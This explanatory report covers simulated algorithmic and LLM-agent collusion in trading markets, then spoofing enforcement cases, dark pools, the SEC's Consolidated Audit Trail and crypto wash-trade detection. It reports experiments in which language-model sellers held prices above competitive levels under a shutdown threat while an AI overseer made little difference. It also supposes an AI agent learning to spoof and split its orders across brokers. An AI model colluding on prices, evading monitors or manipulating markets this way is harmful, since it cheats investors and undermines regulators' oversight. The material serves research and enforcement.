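How much the price reveals depends on the market. Dou and colleagues prove that price triggers cannot work when there is a lot of noise trading or too few information-insensitive investors. With too few of these investors, the market maker sets the price mainly by inferring what the speculators know. The speculators then have to protect their information by keeping their orders small relative to the noise, so the price reveals little about either one's trading. In the simulations, the index also declined as the number of speculators grew beyond about four. Dou and colleagues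 point out in an earlier version of the paper that this kind of collusion relies on informative prices but makes them less informative.

Real programs may not get this far. In the team's experiments, the programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If each period lasts one second, even 20 million would take more than three years of US trading hours, though at one millisecond each they would fit into a single day. A firm could train its program in a simulator, but competing firms do not normally train their programs against each other.

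The punishment may also be weaker than the original experiments suggest. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained Q-learning programs in a version of the low-noise market and found a profit index of only 0.28. A program did respond when its rival cheated, but so mildly that cheating still paid, by about 1% of a normal period's profit. Tran and Yu's programs put 15 times as much weight on each new experience as those of Dou and colleagues, which may explain the difference. If so, collusion through price triggers depends heavily on how engineers tune the learning.

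### Holding back without watching anyone

In the high-noise version of the market, Dou and colleagues' programs did not react when the team forced one of them to cheat. Each program still made about 54 units of profit per period, roughly the same as in the other version. The cause was a learning error that the team calls over-pruning, in which a program gives up on aggressive trading after a few unlucky losses.

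Suppose a program estimates that a large order earns $10 and a small one $8, and both estimates are right. It places the large order, but noise traders happen to buy heavily at the same time, the price jumps, and the program loses $90. With a learning rate of 0.1, and ignoring later periods, its estimate for the large order falls to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−90) = $0. It now almost always places the small order, so its estimate for the large one stays too low. If good luck had instead earned it $110, the estimate would have risen to $20, the program would have kept placing large orders, and ordinary results would have brought the estimate back towards $10. The program corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. This affects large orders most because their profits vary most.

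Both programs end up trading too little, as a cartel would, but neither is responding to the other, so over-pruning survives in an opaque market. Even if a venue hid every order, removed every name and delayed every price report, a program would still avoid the orders that once lost it money. In the simulations, more noise made this form of collusion stronger. The weight the programs gave to future profits made little difference to it, whereas price triggers worked better when that weight was greater.

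Tran and Yu's experiments support this explanation. Their index of how much the programs traded, again with 0 for competition and 1 for a cartel, was 0.86 in the noisier market. Programs that counted only the current period's profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even less than a cartel would, with an index of 1.24. A single program with no rival also traded too little. When the programs could also learn from the profits that other orders would have made, the effect disappeared and the index was −0.10.

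Dou and colleagues still count this as collusion. Their definition requires profits above the competitive level and a chance to gain in the short term at the others' expense, but not intent. Tran and Yu reserve the word for cases where somebody punishes cheating. The difference matters in practice because high profits are easier to end when they come from a mistake than when a threat sustains them. A firm that fixes its program's mistake can take profits from the others without fear of retaliation.

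In Dou and colleagues' simulations, a program with a lower learning rate, which gives less weight to each new experience, makes fewer of these errors. When a program with a low rate faced one with a high rate in the noisy market, it had an index of about 1.2 and its rival only 0.1. When both had low rates, each had about 0.2. A firm therefore has a strong reason to reduce its program's errors, though all firms are worse off if they all do so. Programs allowed to choose their own learning rate settled on high rates together. I would not expect that to carry over easily to firms, because their engineers can test whether larger orders would have made more money. It is more plausible where many firms buy the same software from one supplier and cannot change how it learns.

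Collusion was weaker in markets with intermediate noise than in those with low or high noise. Goldstein says in a summary that it did not occur at intermediate levels, but the paper shows that profits there, though lower, were still above the competitive level. Some runs ended with price triggers and others with over-pruning.

The two forms of collusion also take money from partly different people. With little noise, the speculators' combined profit of 108 came almost entirely from the information-insensitive investors. With a lot of noise, those investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. The market maker roughly broke even in both cases.

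### Language models that can talk

Agents built on language models might collude differently, since they can send each other messages and were trained on text that discusses cartels. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated metals market with five buyers and five sellers. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, the agents could post prices, and the software matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices and set the trade price halfway between them. The study used $90 as the competitive price.

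In the basic version, GPT-4.1 played the sellers, and each could send one message per round to all the others. The researchers ran ten sessions of this version and ten of a version without messages. They also tried adding an overseer, another AI agent that read the sellers' messages and could limit them to five characters. Another addition was a message from a chief executive threatening to shut down sellers with poor profit margins.

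| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

With messages, the sellers' asking prices stayed above $90 and became more alike over time. Without messages, they were not above $90 after the first ten rounds. Pressure for profit raised prices much more than messages did, and under that pressure the overseer made almost no difference.

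These results are weaker evidence of a cartel than they first appear. The uncertainty ranges for the average price with and without messages overlap. Sellers who could talk also made less total profit than those who could not, despite higher prices, which implies that they sold fewer lots. The $90 benchmark is somewhat arbitrary. With five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would balance supply and demand, so a price of $96 may just reflect tough bargaining. The experiment also did not test what would happen to a seller who undercut the others.

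### Forcing one agent to cheat

Tran and Yu designed an audit to answer that last question. They pause a simulated market and copy it, including the agents' histories and all the random events to come. In the copy, they force one agent to cheat for a single period. Then they let both versions continue and compare how the other agent behaves. Since the two versions otherwise match, any systematic difference is a response to the cheating.

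Suppose two sellers both charge 1.81, and in the copy one of them cuts its price to 1.63. If the other also charges 1.63 in the next period, its response is 1, a full match. A partial response does not prove punishment, because a seller who cares only about current profit would also match about 0.29 to 0.44 of a rival's price cut. Tran and Yu call the outcome enforcement if the response is larger than that and the seller that cut its price first does not gain overall.

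The researchers first checked that the audit can detect punishment. Q-learning programs in this pricing game, already known to punish, cut their prices 1.3 times as much as the cheater did, and cheating lost money. The researchers also told agents running a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to punish cheating in a trading market based on Kyle's model. When these agents could see each other's orders, they responded clearly, averaging 0.34 on a scale of how aggressively they traded.

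When the agents could see only the total order, the response fell to 0.06, indistinguishable from zero. They often punished when nobody had cheated, and as a result traded almost 40% more than they had agreed. This happened because cheating is hard to see among random orders. Tran and Yu calculate that when the asset's value is one standard deviation from its average, a cheat in a two-trader cartel shifts the total order by only 0.27 standard deviations of the noise. A trader that treated anything more than one standard deviation above the expected total as cheating would raise a false alarm in 16% of honest periods and notice the cheat in only 23% of dishonest ones. With the profits in the example at the start of this section, the cartel would need to notice it in 56%.

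Tran and Yu then tested agents that had no instruction to punish. Of 140 tests on language-model traders, only two showed a response significantly above zero, about as many as chance would produce. Even when the agents could see each other's orders, none of the 24 tests showed a significant response. These experiments therefore found no enforcement that opacity could weaken.

Some of these agents still looked like a cartel. In a market with little random trading, a pair of Qwen3-8B traders had an index of −5.10, far more competitive than the competitive benchmark. In a market with four times as much random trading, their index was 1.37, beyond that of a perfect cartel. The right order size grows with the amount of random trading, but these agents placed nearly the same orders in both markets. Their profits in the second market were no higher than competitive ones. An investigator who compared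 only trading volumes with a benchmark could have mistaken their failure to adjust order size for collusion.

The agents' writing was also a poor guide to their behavior. When Qwen3-8B traders could exchange messages, 79–84% of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and the traders did not respond to cheating. In the pricing game, several models wrote about price wars that they never started. GPT-5.2 was the exception and fully matched a 10% price cut. Even so, it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

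The rival a model trains against can change how it sets prices. Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, in the pricing game. Copies trained against each other learned to charge a fixed markup, with prices near the competitive level, and ignored their rival. Agents trained against a rival that always copied their last price learned to keep prices high, because the rival would match any cut. Agents trained against a rival that frequently undercut them learned to match its cuts.

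The researchers then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself, as might happen if competing firms used the same model. In the clearest comparison, agents that had trained against a copying rival and agents that had trained against an undercutting rival both charged twice their cost and made about 1.5 times the competitive profit. They differed in how they responded when their partner cut its price by 10%. The agents trained against the copying rival did not respond, so the cut was profitable, while those trained against the undercutting rival matched it in full, so the cut lost money. This enforcement was fragile. It appeared in four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

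None of the language models discovered a full price war, the costlier punishment that would have deterred the undercutting rival. They hardly ever tried one, even though it would have been profitable in the long run. Q-learning programs, which try every price at random, discovered it in 49 of 50 runs, though with 30 times as much experience. When the researchers inserted price wars into the language model's training, it learned to use them. A firm could therefore probably train its agent to punish rivals. But if it rewards only profit, it may be less likely to produce such an agent by accident than the Q-learning studies suggest.

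The audit forces the agent to cheat for only one period, so it could miss an agent that punishes only repeated cheating. The strongest model among the traders was GPT-5.5, running at low reasoning effort, and the trained models were far smaller than those customers connect to brokerage accounts. More capable agents may find strategies that these did not.

The two kinds of trained pair posted the same prices and made the same profits in nearly every period, so an investigator could not have told them apart even with a complete record of the market. To find out which agents were enforcing high prices, the investigator would need working copies of the agents and a realistic replica of the market to run them in, which regulators rarely have.

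## How do dark pools and split orders hide manipulation, and what does a market-wide audit trail recover?

A broker can check its own customers' orders, and an exchange can check the orders it receives, but neither sees the rest of the market. A trader who places fake orders through one firm and real ones through another can make each set look harmless. In US share markets, regulators can combine the two sets of orders and detect the scheme using the Consolidated Audit Trail, a record that exchanges and brokers have spent more than a decade building and disputing.

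### How a displayed order changes a hidden price

Dark pools and wholesalers base their prices on the best displayed bid and offer, so anyone who changes those quotes also changes the price of trades elsewhere.

Suppose the best bid for a rarely traded share is $20.00 and the best offer is $20.40. A hidden buy order in a dark pool would trade at the midpoint, $20.20. If somebody then displays an order on an exchange to sell 100 shares at $20.10, that becomes the best offer and the midpoint falls to $20.05. The hidden order now trades at 15 cents less per share, even if it is for 10,000 shares, because the best bid and offer depend on the prices of displayed orders and not on their sizes, above a small minimum.

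Placing the sell order is legitimate if the seller really wants to sell, but it is spoofing if the seller is also the hidden buyer and intends to cancel. Spoofing of this kind works best in thin markets. In a busy share, the gap between the best bid and offer is often a single cent, which leaves no room to display a price inside it. Other traders may also accept a fake order before its owner can cancel it.

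Someone monitoring the exchange sees a trader place a small order and soon cancel it. This is ordinary, because honest traders cancel most of their orders as prices change. Someone monitoring the dark pool sees a purchase at the midpoint, as the pool's rules specify.

### Eleven minutes on 10 January 2025

A recent case shows the problem, although it involved orders that brokers and wholesalers filled internally rather than orders in a dark pool. In *SEC v. Cerisano*, a civil complaint of 10 August 2026, the SEC (2026) alleges that Frank Cerisano, a former professional trader in Las Vegas, spoofed shares at least 3,000 times between May 2021 and April 2025. According to the complaint, he typically displayed the fake orders on an exchange through one broker and placed the real orders through another, usually a retail brokerage. The second broker or a wholesaler filled many of the real orders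 internally, so other traders never saw them.

One of the SEC's examples involved after-hours trading in an exchange-traded fund, whose shares trade like those of a company. At 6:25 p.m., the best bid was $61.58 and the best offer was $62.04, a gap of 46 cents. During regular hours that day, the gap had averaged about one cent.

Over the next five minutes, one account displayed nine sell orders, totaling 5,600 shares, at lower and lower prices. The best offer fell to $61.65. Meanwhile, the account at the other broker bought 15,700 shares at an average of $61.67. Cerisano then cancelled the remaining sell orders, and the best offer returned to $62.04.

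A minute later, he allegedly did the same in reverse. Ten displayed buy orders, for 5,300 shares, raised the best bid from $61.57 to $61.87, and the second account sold its 15,700 shares at an average of $61.85. After he cancelled the last displayed order, the best bid returned to $61.57.

The profit was about $2,884, or 18 cents a share, although the displayed prices ended almost where they started. A trader who had bought at the displayed price of $62.04 and sold at the displayed price of $61.57 would have lost about $7,400. Buying and selling at the undisturbed midpoint would have roughly broken even.

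The fake orders here were about a third the size of the real ones, whereas in the usual description of spoofing they are much larger. A surveillance system that looked only for large cancelled orders could therefore have missed them. The table shows what each observer could probably see, assuming a broker or wholesaler filled the real orders internally.

| Observer | What it could see | Innocent explanation |
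|---|---|---|
| Broker with the displayed orders | 19 orders, most or all cancelled | A customer whose prices nobody accepted |
| Exchange showing those orders | The same orders and the broker that sent them | Traders revising prices in a quiet market |
| Broker with the real orders | A purchase and sale of 15,700 shares within about ten minutes | A successful day trader |
| Wholesaler, if one filled them | Orders from a retail broker at current prices | Ordinary retail business |
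| Public | Moving quotes and off-exchange trades without names | Thin evening trading |

### Why the first broker caught it and later ones did not

Cerisano had earlier placed both kinds of order through one account, and the broker noticed within a day. On 24 February 2021, a compliance officer emailed him about the previous day's trading. According to the SEC, he had placed a hidden order to buy 2,000 shares and then displayed four sell orders within 55 seconds. These made up as much as 84% of the shares on offer at the ten best prices. The midpoint fell, the hidden order bought 1,295 shares, and he cancelled all four sell orders two seconds after the last purchase.

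The broker could see this whole sequence. It warned him again on 26 February and in April, and told him in May that it would close his account.

He then traded through eight accounts at other firms, usually placing the fake orders at one and the real orders at another. The SEC alleges that these brokers failed to detect the scheme because each could see only one side of it. When he occasionally placed both kinds of order through a single account, that account's broker noticed and wrote to him. The brokers' surveillance evidently worked when they had the data, which suggests that they were not simply less careful than the first broker.

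Cerisano also asked his first broker to reopen his account and let him place orders on only one side of the market. This would have prevented spoofing within that account, but the SEC regards the request as an attempt to get another account for the split scheme. In October 2024, a different broker questioned his trading, found his explanation unconvincing and barred him from trading outside regular hours. About ten minutes later, he told the broker to close the account and wire his money to another firm.

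The SEC (2026) announced that Cerisano had agreed to settle the case without admitting the allegations. Subject to court approval, he would repay $1,115,672 plus about $26,000 in interest and pay a penalty of about $335,000. For five years, he would also have to give a copy of the complaint and judgment to any broker where he opens, keeps or trades in an account. This would warn new brokers about him, which his earlier brokers had not done for each other.

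The announcement acknowledges FINRA's help but does not explain how the investigation began. The case is evidence that regulators can eventually reconstruct a split-order scheme, but weaker evidence that they notice one quickly, because the alleged spoofing continued for almost four years after the first broker closed the account.

### A guilty plea and a set of notes

Mingran Wang, a fund manager and day trader in California, pleaded guilty to securities fraud over a similar scheme. Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *DOJ and SEC Bring Parallel Spoofing Actions Against Fund Founder* (2026) reports that the case involved more than 3,000 instances of spoofing between October 2021 and November 2024. Wang agreed to forfeit more than $1.3 million. He faces up to five years in prison, and the court scheduled sentencing for 30 September 2026. He also settled a parallel civil case brought by the SEC (2026),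 and the court will decide any repayment and penalty in that case.

Wang used one account at one broker for the fake orders and three accounts at another for the real ones. He chose American Depositary Receipts (US-traded securities that represent shares in foreign companies) that had few other buyers and sellers. In one example from January 2023, the SEC (2026) says Wang lowered the best offer from $7.38 to $7.04 with a series of orders to sell just 100 shares each. He then bought 4,400 shares at about the midpoint through an account in his wife's name. The next day, he raised the best bid in the same way and sold the shares for a profit of about $1,270. No one else traded that security on either day.

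His notes show that he understood what the split achieved. At the time, one broker was asking him about money laundering and the other was blocking him from moving money out. He wrote that the second broker, presumably the one with the fake orders, "got no clue since didn't make money there". In 2016, by contrast, a broker had noticed possible wash trading between his account and his brother's because it held both.

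The notes also made intent much easier to prove. One read that the "most important thing is to hide", and Wang told investigators that he had tried to "walk the price up". In the Cerisano case, the SEC relies on the first broker's warnings to show that Cerisano knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that his trading was illegal. In a smaller case the previous December, Artur Khachatryan settled allegations that he made $373,885 from spoofing over two years (SEC, 2025).

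All three cases concern people, apparently using ordinary trading software. An AI agent that learned to spoof because it was profitable could produce the same pattern of orders without leaving notes or a confession. It might also split its orders without trying to hide anything. Displayed orders move prices because other traders can see them, while a wholesaler may be the cheapest place to fill a real order. An agent with access to both could therefore learn to display the orders that move the price and send the real ones to a wholesaler. Its brokers would still be unable to see the whole pattern.

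### When the operator of the dark pool is the weak point

A dark pool's operator sees both sides of every trade in the pool and can watch for abuse, but its customers have to trust what it tells them about that monitoring. In cases settled between 2016 and 2018, the SEC found that four large operators had misled their customers.

Barclays had promised to protect customers of its LX dark pool from aggressive traders. In *Barclays, Credit Suisse Charged With Dark Pool Violations* (2016), the SEC found that Barclays did not police the pool continuously or run weekly surveillance reports, though it had said it did both. Barclays also moved some traders from its most aggressive categories to the least aggressive. Customers who had chosen to avoid aggressive traders continued to trade with them.

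Barclays also misrepresented the data it used to calculate the best bid and offer. It said it used direct feeds from the exchanges, but it combined them with slower feeds. If the true midpoint has risen from $10.01 to $10.05 and a pool still uses the old figure, a fast trader can buy there at $10.01 and sell elsewhere for more. The price would look fair to the customer who sold at $10.01.

Credit Suisse told customers that it scored traders objectively and would remove "opportunistic" ones from Light Pool, a related venue. The SEC found that the scoring was partly subjective and that the firm did not use it in the venue's first year. Traders who scored badly could keep trading under other system IDs. Credit Suisse's systems also alerted two high-frequency trading firms, which use computers to trade very rapidly, to the existence of customers' orders. Its Crossfinder pool accepted and executed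 more than 117 million orders priced at illegal fractions of a cent.

Citigroup had assured users of Citi Match that high-frequency traders could not trade there. According to the SEC (2018), two of its most active users could reasonably be considered high-frequency traders, and they executed more than $9 billion of orders. An operator has little reason to scrutinize customers who bring it that much business. For more than two years, Citigroup also sent almost half of Citi Match orders to other venues without disclosing it. Some users received confirmations that wrongly indicated their trades had taken place on Citi Match. An investigator who relied on those users' records would have looked for the trades on the wrong venue.

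The fourth operator, ITG, leaked information. The SEC (2018) found that, from 2010 to 2015, ITG sent out daily lists of the 100 shares with the most orders or trades of certain kinds in its POSIT pool. It told some high-frequency firms that they could use the lists to find customers who still needed to trade. It also split the pool in two without telling customers, even when they asked. The SEC had already charged ITG in 2015 with running an undisclosed trading desk that used customers' confidential information to trade in the pool.

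| Operator | Year settled | Total paid | Admitted wrongdoing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | 2016 | $70 million | Yes |
| Credit Suisse | 2016 | $84.3 million | No |
| Citigroup and affiliate | 2018 | About $12.9 million | No |
| ITG and affiliate | 2018 | $12 million | No |

The amounts for Barclays and Credit Suisse include payments to New York's attorney general. The four settlements in the table concerned false statements, leaks and breaches of the rules for running a venue, and none accused a customer of manipulating prices. But manipulation can go unnoticed in a pool whose operator does not carry out the checks it advertises.

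### Public disclosures, and the cases since

In July 2018, the SEC adopted a rule that requires operators of dark pools for listed shares to describe their business publicly on Form ATS-N. ATS stands for alternative trading system, the legal category that includes dark pools. The form covers many of the subjects on which the four firms had misled customers. An operator must say whether it or its affiliates trade in the pool, how it sorts customers into groups, which market data it uses and who can see confidential orders.

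The form gives customers something to compare with their own results and gives the SEC a written statement to enforce. But it describes how a pool is supposed to work and does not record who traded, and the SEC does not vouch for its accuracy. Single-dealer platforms fall outside the rule because they do not bring together multiple buyers and sellers.

Recent cases suggest that confidentiality remains a problem. The SEC (2014) charged Liquidnet with improperly using customers' confidential trading information to market its services. Stempel reported for Reuters that in January 2025 Liquidnet agreed to pay $5 million over further failures to protect such information and over its controls on customers' trading, which included a default credit limit of $1 billion. The SEC explained in its order that only staff who run a pool or check its compliance should have access to confidential trading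 information, partly to stop it from leaking to other parts of the firm.

Liquidnet did not admit wrongdoing in the 2025 case. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions July 2026* (2026) lists a $250,000 fine against the firm in May 2026 for inaccurate monthly reports on how it had executed orders. Outsiders use such reports to compare venues.

Wholesalers hold similar confidential information. Virtu, one of the largest, agreed to pay a $2.5 million penalty over allegations that almost all employees of a subsidiary could look up customers' names and trades, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virtu to Pay $2.5 Million in SEC’s Client Trade Data Case* (2025).

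SEC action against operators is nevertheless rare, according to Global Relay's *SEC fines ATS operator over Market Access Rule, Reg ATS violations*, an article on the Liquidnet settlement. It cites an $800,000 fine in 2022 as the previous example.

A FINRA case from May 2026 deals more directly with spoofing. It concerned Blue Ocean, an overnight venue that displays orders and so is not a dark pool. FINRA found that Blue Ocean's monitoring had consisted mainly of one employee reading two reports by hand, and that in practice it had no surveillance for spoofing. Blue Ocean handled 95% of overnight trading, according to FINRA's announcement, and paid a $550,000 fine. Overnight markets are usually thin, like the evening market in which Cerisano allegedly traded, and an AI agent can trade in them all night.

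### How the audit trail joins the two halves

Before the Consolidated Audit Trail, US regulators had several incomplete records. One was the "blue sheet" system, in which brokers answer regulators' questions about trades and name the customers involved. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that blue sheets cover only completed trades. For the evening of 10 January, they would show one account buying and selling 15,700 shares, but they would omit any fake order that Cerisano cancelled before it traded.

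In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to plan a single audit trail, and it approved their plan in 2016. They reported in July 2024 that the system was complete. It records when a firm receives an order, sends it elsewhere, changes it, cancels it or executes it. Firms normally report by the next morning, so regulators cannot use the trail to stop a trade in progress.

The system follows an order by linking the labels that different firms give it. Suppose a broker labels a customer's order A17 and sends it to a wholesaler. The wholesaler labels it W903 and passes part of it to an exchange, which labels that part X55. Each firm reports enough information for the system to match its label with the next one in the chain. The system then gives the whole chain a single order number.

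To follow a customer, the system uses a code. In its January 2026 SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), the SEC describes how the trail creates this code without storing the customer's social security or taxpayer number:

1. The broker converts the number into a scrambled value. It sends this value to a separate part of the system and keeps the original number.
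2. The system scrambles the value again to produce a CAT Customer ID, which it does not share with the broker.
3. The system connects this ID to the broker's own label for the account and, through that label, to the account's orders.

Two brokers that start from the same taxpayer number produce the same customer ID. A regulator can therefore search for one ID in one security and see orders from both brokers in sequence, which neither broker could do alone. For 10 January, that search should return 38 orders placed within about eleven minutes, 19 displayed on one side of the market and 19 filled on the other.

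The ID can also help when a trader uses a relative's account. The plan defines a customer as the account holder and anyone else from whom the broker may accept trading instructions. Wang had trading authority over his wife's account, so the trail should link that account to his ID as well as hers. This depends on the broker knowing about the arrangement. If someone logs in with another person's password, the trail shows only that person.

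After linking orders, regulators still need a way to pick out suspicious patterns so they can decide which customers to investigate. Many honest traders also cancel most of their orders and buy and sell the same share within minutes.

### Removing the names

The trail was originally meant to hold names and other personal details, but the SEC scaled this back in three steps. In 2020, it allowed the trail to operate without social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025, it removed the requirement to report names, addresses and birth years for most US individuals. The order of 13 January 2026 made both changes permanent, extended them to foreign individuals and companies, and provided for deleting personal data already in the trail.

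The customer ID remains, and a regulator can find out who is behind it by giving the broker the attached account label and asking for the name. The SEC reasoned in 2025 that this indirect method was efficient enough, and that increasingly sophisticated attackers had made it more dangerous to keep everyone's details in one place.

After the change, regulators should still notice a split scheme like Cerisano's about as easily, because the ID still links the accounts, but tracing the customer takes an extra step. The loss could be greater where several people work together. Regulators can no longer search the trail for customers who share an address or a surname. They must instead request details from each broker, which an investigator who doesn't yet suspect a connection may never do.

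Some brokers wanted to go further. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, suggested that the exchanges might be able to eliminate the customer database. It pointed out that the database accounted for about $35.5 million of the 2025 budget, while removing only the personal details would save about $12 million. The New York Stock Exchange, writing for a group of exchanges, replied that the exchanges need customer IDs for their regulatory work, and that without them brokers would face more blue-sheet requests and higher costs. It was willing to give up the database only after another reliable way of identifying customers was in place.

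Removing names from the audit trail does not resolve the privacy objection. The trail still holds years of trading by people who are not suspected of wrongdoing, and a persistent code links each person's trades. The records are therefore pseudonymous, much like the history of a blockchain wallet. Someone who obtained the data and knew the exact time and size of one trade might be able to find the rest of that person's trades. Regulators can also turn a code into a name by asking a broker. Supporters can reply that regulators need a specific regulatory purpose to examine a customer's trading, and that the public cannot see the data.

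The dispute is partly about whom investors fear. Removing names from the audit trail protects them well against a thief who wants a list of wealthy people and their addresses. It does much less for investors who object to the government having their trading records, because the government can still get their names.

### Is the trail worth its cost?

In April 2026, the SEC opened a review of the audit trail and asked for comments on nearly every aspect of it, from who pays to whether it should "strike a different balance between privacy considerations and regulatory need". Cost was a main reason. In 2016, the SEC estimated that the trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The initial budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. After efforts to cut costs, the budget for 2026 was about $156 million, still almost three times the estimate.

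Much of the increase comes from the amount of data. The trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024, compared with the roughly 14.6 trillion records a year projected in the 2016 plan. One reason is that dealers constantly update their quotes for options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. The median number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion by March 2025. The SEC warns that longer trading hours could add further volume. Longer hours would also create more thin trading, in which prices are easiest to move, so they may make the trail both more expensive and more useful.

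The profits from spoofing look small beside these costs, but that comparison leaves out the schemes the trail deters and its other uses, such as reconstructing a market crash. Wang and Cerisano together allegedly made about $2.4 million, each over more than three years, which would pay for less than a week of the trail at its 2026 budget. A fairer test would be how many cases regulators could not have brought without the trail, or would have brought years later. Cerisano's case does not settle this, because most of the alleged trading took place before the exchanges declared the trail complete.

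The strongest practical argument for the trail is that the alternative is slow. The SEC describes the earlier process of combining records from different sources as cumbersome and error-prone, partly because the records often lacked a common label. It also states that the trail is regulators' only source of order-level information across markets. A cheaper trail could perhaps store fewer options quotes or keep data for less time. Dropping customer IDs would be a much worse way to save money for anyone concerned with spoofing, because the IDs connect the two accounts in a split scheme.

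Opponents have also gone to court. A lawsuit in Texas challenges the SEC's authority to require the trail, but in February 2026 the court agreed to keep the case on hold until 15 July. In 2025, a federal appeals court threw out an SEC order on how exchanges and brokers share the trail's costs. The SEC approved a new funding arrangement in March 2026, and opponents challenged it within days.

### What the trail leaves out

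The trail identifies customers of US brokers, who are not always the people who decided to trade. A foreign bank may use one "omnibus" account for many clients, in which case the trail shows the bank as the account holder. An investigator then has to ask the bank who its clients were, and the bank may be in a country that restricts what it can reveal. In 2026, FINRA fined Pictet Overseas $610,000 for failures in monitoring trades in low-priced securities. Most of those trades had come through an omnibus account held by the firm's affiliate.

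The trail also does not identify which algorithm or AI agent chose an order, although some other markets require firms to tag orders with this information. If a customer trades by hand and also runs two agents, all three can share one customer ID. Robinhood gives a connected agent a separate account, which makes the agent's orders easier to distinguish, but an investigator would still have to learn from Robinhood that the account belongs to an agent. The trail would not contain the customer's instructions to the agent or the agent's reasons for an order.

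Regulators can use a customer ID to link one owner's accounts across many brokers, but the ID doesn't show whether a thousand customers with separate IDs all use the same model. If those customers' agents learned to hold back from competing, as trading programs have done in simulations, the audit trail would show a thousand unrelated people making similar choices. Regulators could notice the similarity, but they would need other evidence to find its cause.

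The audit trail leaves out most crypto trading. It covers US-listed shares and options, and shares that trade over the counter. If an agent buys shares in a bitcoin fund through a US broker and trades bitcoin on an overseas exchange, the trail records only the fund orders. If the agent pushed up the price of bitcoin to profit from its fund shares, the trail would show only that a customer had bought the shares at a good time.

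## How are manipulators found and prosecuted in pseudonymous crypto markets?

The Consolidated Audit Trail leaves out most crypto trading, but blockchain exchanges record trades publicly, without traders' names. An investigator may therefore notice a suspicious trade within minutes but take years to identify the trader. US prosecutors have still identified the people behind several large schemes. Convicting them has been harder, because judges have had to apply old fraud and commodities laws to markets that run on software and often have no written rules.

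### What a blockchain records

When a wallet's owner moves crypto-assets, the blockchain records the sending and receiving addresses, the asset, the amount and the time. If the owner trades on a blockchain exchange, the blockchain also records what they gave up and what they received.

Researchers can therefore study a whole market without asking anyone for data. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected every trade from November 2022 to October 2025 on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on elections, sports and other events. The 67.7 million trades were worth $15.5 billion and came from 1.33 million wallets.

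Polymarket matches its customers' orders outside the blockchain and records only completed trades on it, so a spoofer's cancelled orders would never reach the public record. Blockchain data are much more useful for finding wash trading, because wash trades are completed and both sides are recorded.

### From a wallet to a name

One person can control thousands of wallets, so an investigator first has to work out which ones have the same owner. A new wallet usually needs a little of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees, and the public record shows which wallet sent it. If one wallet funds 300 new ones, the same person probably controls them all, unless the sender is an exchange paying out to its customers.

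Wallets' behaviour gives further clues. On Polymarket, Sirolly and colleagues found a wallet with the display name "monasa" that repeatedly sold shares to three wallets at a time and bought them back. It did this with 1,811 wallets, all created within the same 18 minutes. In another group, 200 wallets with names beginning with "MAY" traded more than 116 million shares, almost entirely with each other, and lost a combined $57.86.

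Links between wallets can also mislead. In October 2024, ForkLog reported a finding by the blockchain analysts Lookonchain about a wallet that had made more than $11 million by manipulating a token called Saitama. That wallet had once sent 0.01 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to the wallet that created NexFundAI, a token that was part of an FBI undercover operation. A program that groups wallets by funding might have wrongly attributed both wallets to the same owner.

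To get from a group of wallets to a person, an investigator usually needs a company that knows its customers. Many people eventually exchange their crypto-assets for ordinary money, often at a centralised exchange. Such an exchange creates a deposit wallet for each customer and then forwards the money to its main wallet, as Victor and Weintraud (2021) explain in *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*. The deposit wallet connects the public record to the exchange's private one:

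1. The investigator follows the money from the suspicious wallets until some of it reaches a deposit wallet.
2. The investigator asks the exchange which customer uses that deposit wallet, with a court order if necessary.
3. The exchange looks up the customer's identity documents, bank account and login records.
4. The investigator checks whether that customer also controlled the suspicious wallets, since the person who received the money may not be the person who traded.

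The exchange may be in a country that does not cooperate, or may never have checked the customer's identity. The customer may also have bought a verified account, in which case the investigator gets the name of the wrong person.

### Finding closed loops

In the simplest wash trade, a wallet sells to itself. An owner with several wallets can instead pass tokens round a loop, so that every wallet ends up with what it had at the start. Victor and Weintraud looked for both patterns in 8.9 million trades, from 2017 to May 2020, on IDEX and EtherDelta, two early blockchain exchanges where traders dealt directly with each other.

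Even 50 trades have more than a quadrillion combinations, and testing them all would take too long, so the researchers searched only wallets that repeatedly traded in circles. For each token, they drew an arrow from seller to buyer for every trade and looked for groups in which following the arrows led from each wallet to all the others. Such a group can form by chance, so they kept only those that had formed at least 100 times.

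They then added up what each wallet in a group had bought and sold, over periods of an hour, a day and a week. If every wallet's holding had changed by no more than 1% of the average trade size, they labelled the trades as wash trades. Here is how the sum works for a loop of three wallets:

| Trade | Change in A | Change in B | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sells 100 tokens to B | −100 | +100 | 0 |
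| B sells 100 tokens to C | 0 | −100 | +100 |
| C sells 99.5 tokens to A | +99.5 | 0 | −99.5 |
| Total | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

The average trade is 99.8 tokens, so the method allows each wallet's balance to change by about one token. All three wallets stay within that limit, so the method flags the loop. The exchange has recorded 299.5 tokens of trading, although the wallets' balances have barely changed.

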